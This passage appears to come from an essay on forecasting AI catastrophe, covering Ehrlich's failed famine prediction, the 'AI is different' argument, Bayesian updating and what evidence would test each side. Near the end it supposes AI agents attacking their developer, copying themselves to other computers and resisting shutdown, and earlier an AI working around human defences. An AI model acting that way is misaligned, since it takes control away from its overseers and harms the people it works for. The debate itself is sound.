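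This does not excuse Ehrlich, because even if hundreds of millions of people had died, billions would have survived to record that he was right. His failure is therefore evidence about predictions of that kind. The same applies to any warning of a disaster that most people would survive.

Smaller disasters are therefore a better source of evidence. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and may learn something about the larger ones from the results. The systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody knows yet how accurate these forecasts are.

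### The argument that "AI is different"

People worried about AI often answer that past failed predictions don't matter because AI is unlike anything before it. *But AI is Different*, an essay from May 2026, argues that this answer protects their warnings from all historical evidence. One of its examples is that no company sacks its programmers to buy more chips, which suggests that AI progress depends on computing power and that AI systems cannot simply improve themselves. The usual reply is that a more capable system would find a way around the chip shortage.

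The essay describes three ways people can escape the evidence. They can say that superintelligence falls outside every set of past cases, that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, or that a future system, which nobody has described in detail, will differ in whatever way supports their argument. The essay argues that this is why people who know the same facts give enormously different estimates. It adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so nobody should trust an armchair prediction about a system that does not exist.

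A reader replied that history is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but cannot answer some other questions about a new kind of technology. Electricity and television did not automate all intellectual work, but the reader thought this a poor reason to think AI won't, because AI has a much clearer way of doing it. The reader saw no good alternative to careful reasoning about concepts for questions such as how likely people are to lose control of AI. Another commenter, which identified itself as an AI agent, argued that if the future is that hard to predict, sceptics cannot be confident that AI resembles past technologies either.

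"AI is different" is a good answer only when the speaker names a difference that matters to the conclusion. The famine Ehrlich predicted was avoided largely because plant breeders and farmers had years to increase harvests, and a food shortage does not adapt to countermeasures. A capable AI system might act too fast for people to respond, or work around their defences. If so, the reason Ehrlich's prediction failed would not apply to AI. Researchers can test some of the abilities this would require, but saying that enough intelligence can overcome anything does not show that AI systems have them.

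### What would count against each side

Surviving the next decade would be only weak evidence against warnings of extinction from AI. Suppose someone thinks the risk over ten years is equally likely to be 10% or practically zero. After ten safe years, they should still see a 47% chance that the 10% figure was correct (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

High estimates of AI risk should fall if AI systems become far more capable over several years while safeguards hold and break-ins become rarer. They should also fall if developers learn to predict a system's behavior from its training and independent tests confirm the predictions. Someone who would keep the same estimate after all this is making the mistake that *But AI is Different* describes.

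The Breakthrough Journal writers make a testable claim when they say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. A serious attack that such a model carried out against its developer's wishes would count against this claim, as would agents that copied themselves to other computers and resisted efforts to shut them down. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also tried to make predictions that could be used to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

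Waiting for concrete evidence is riskier for sceptics than for their opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that if the warnings are true, such evidence may come too late to use. People who heed false warnings can discover the mistake gradually, though they lose whatever they spent or gave up in the meantime.
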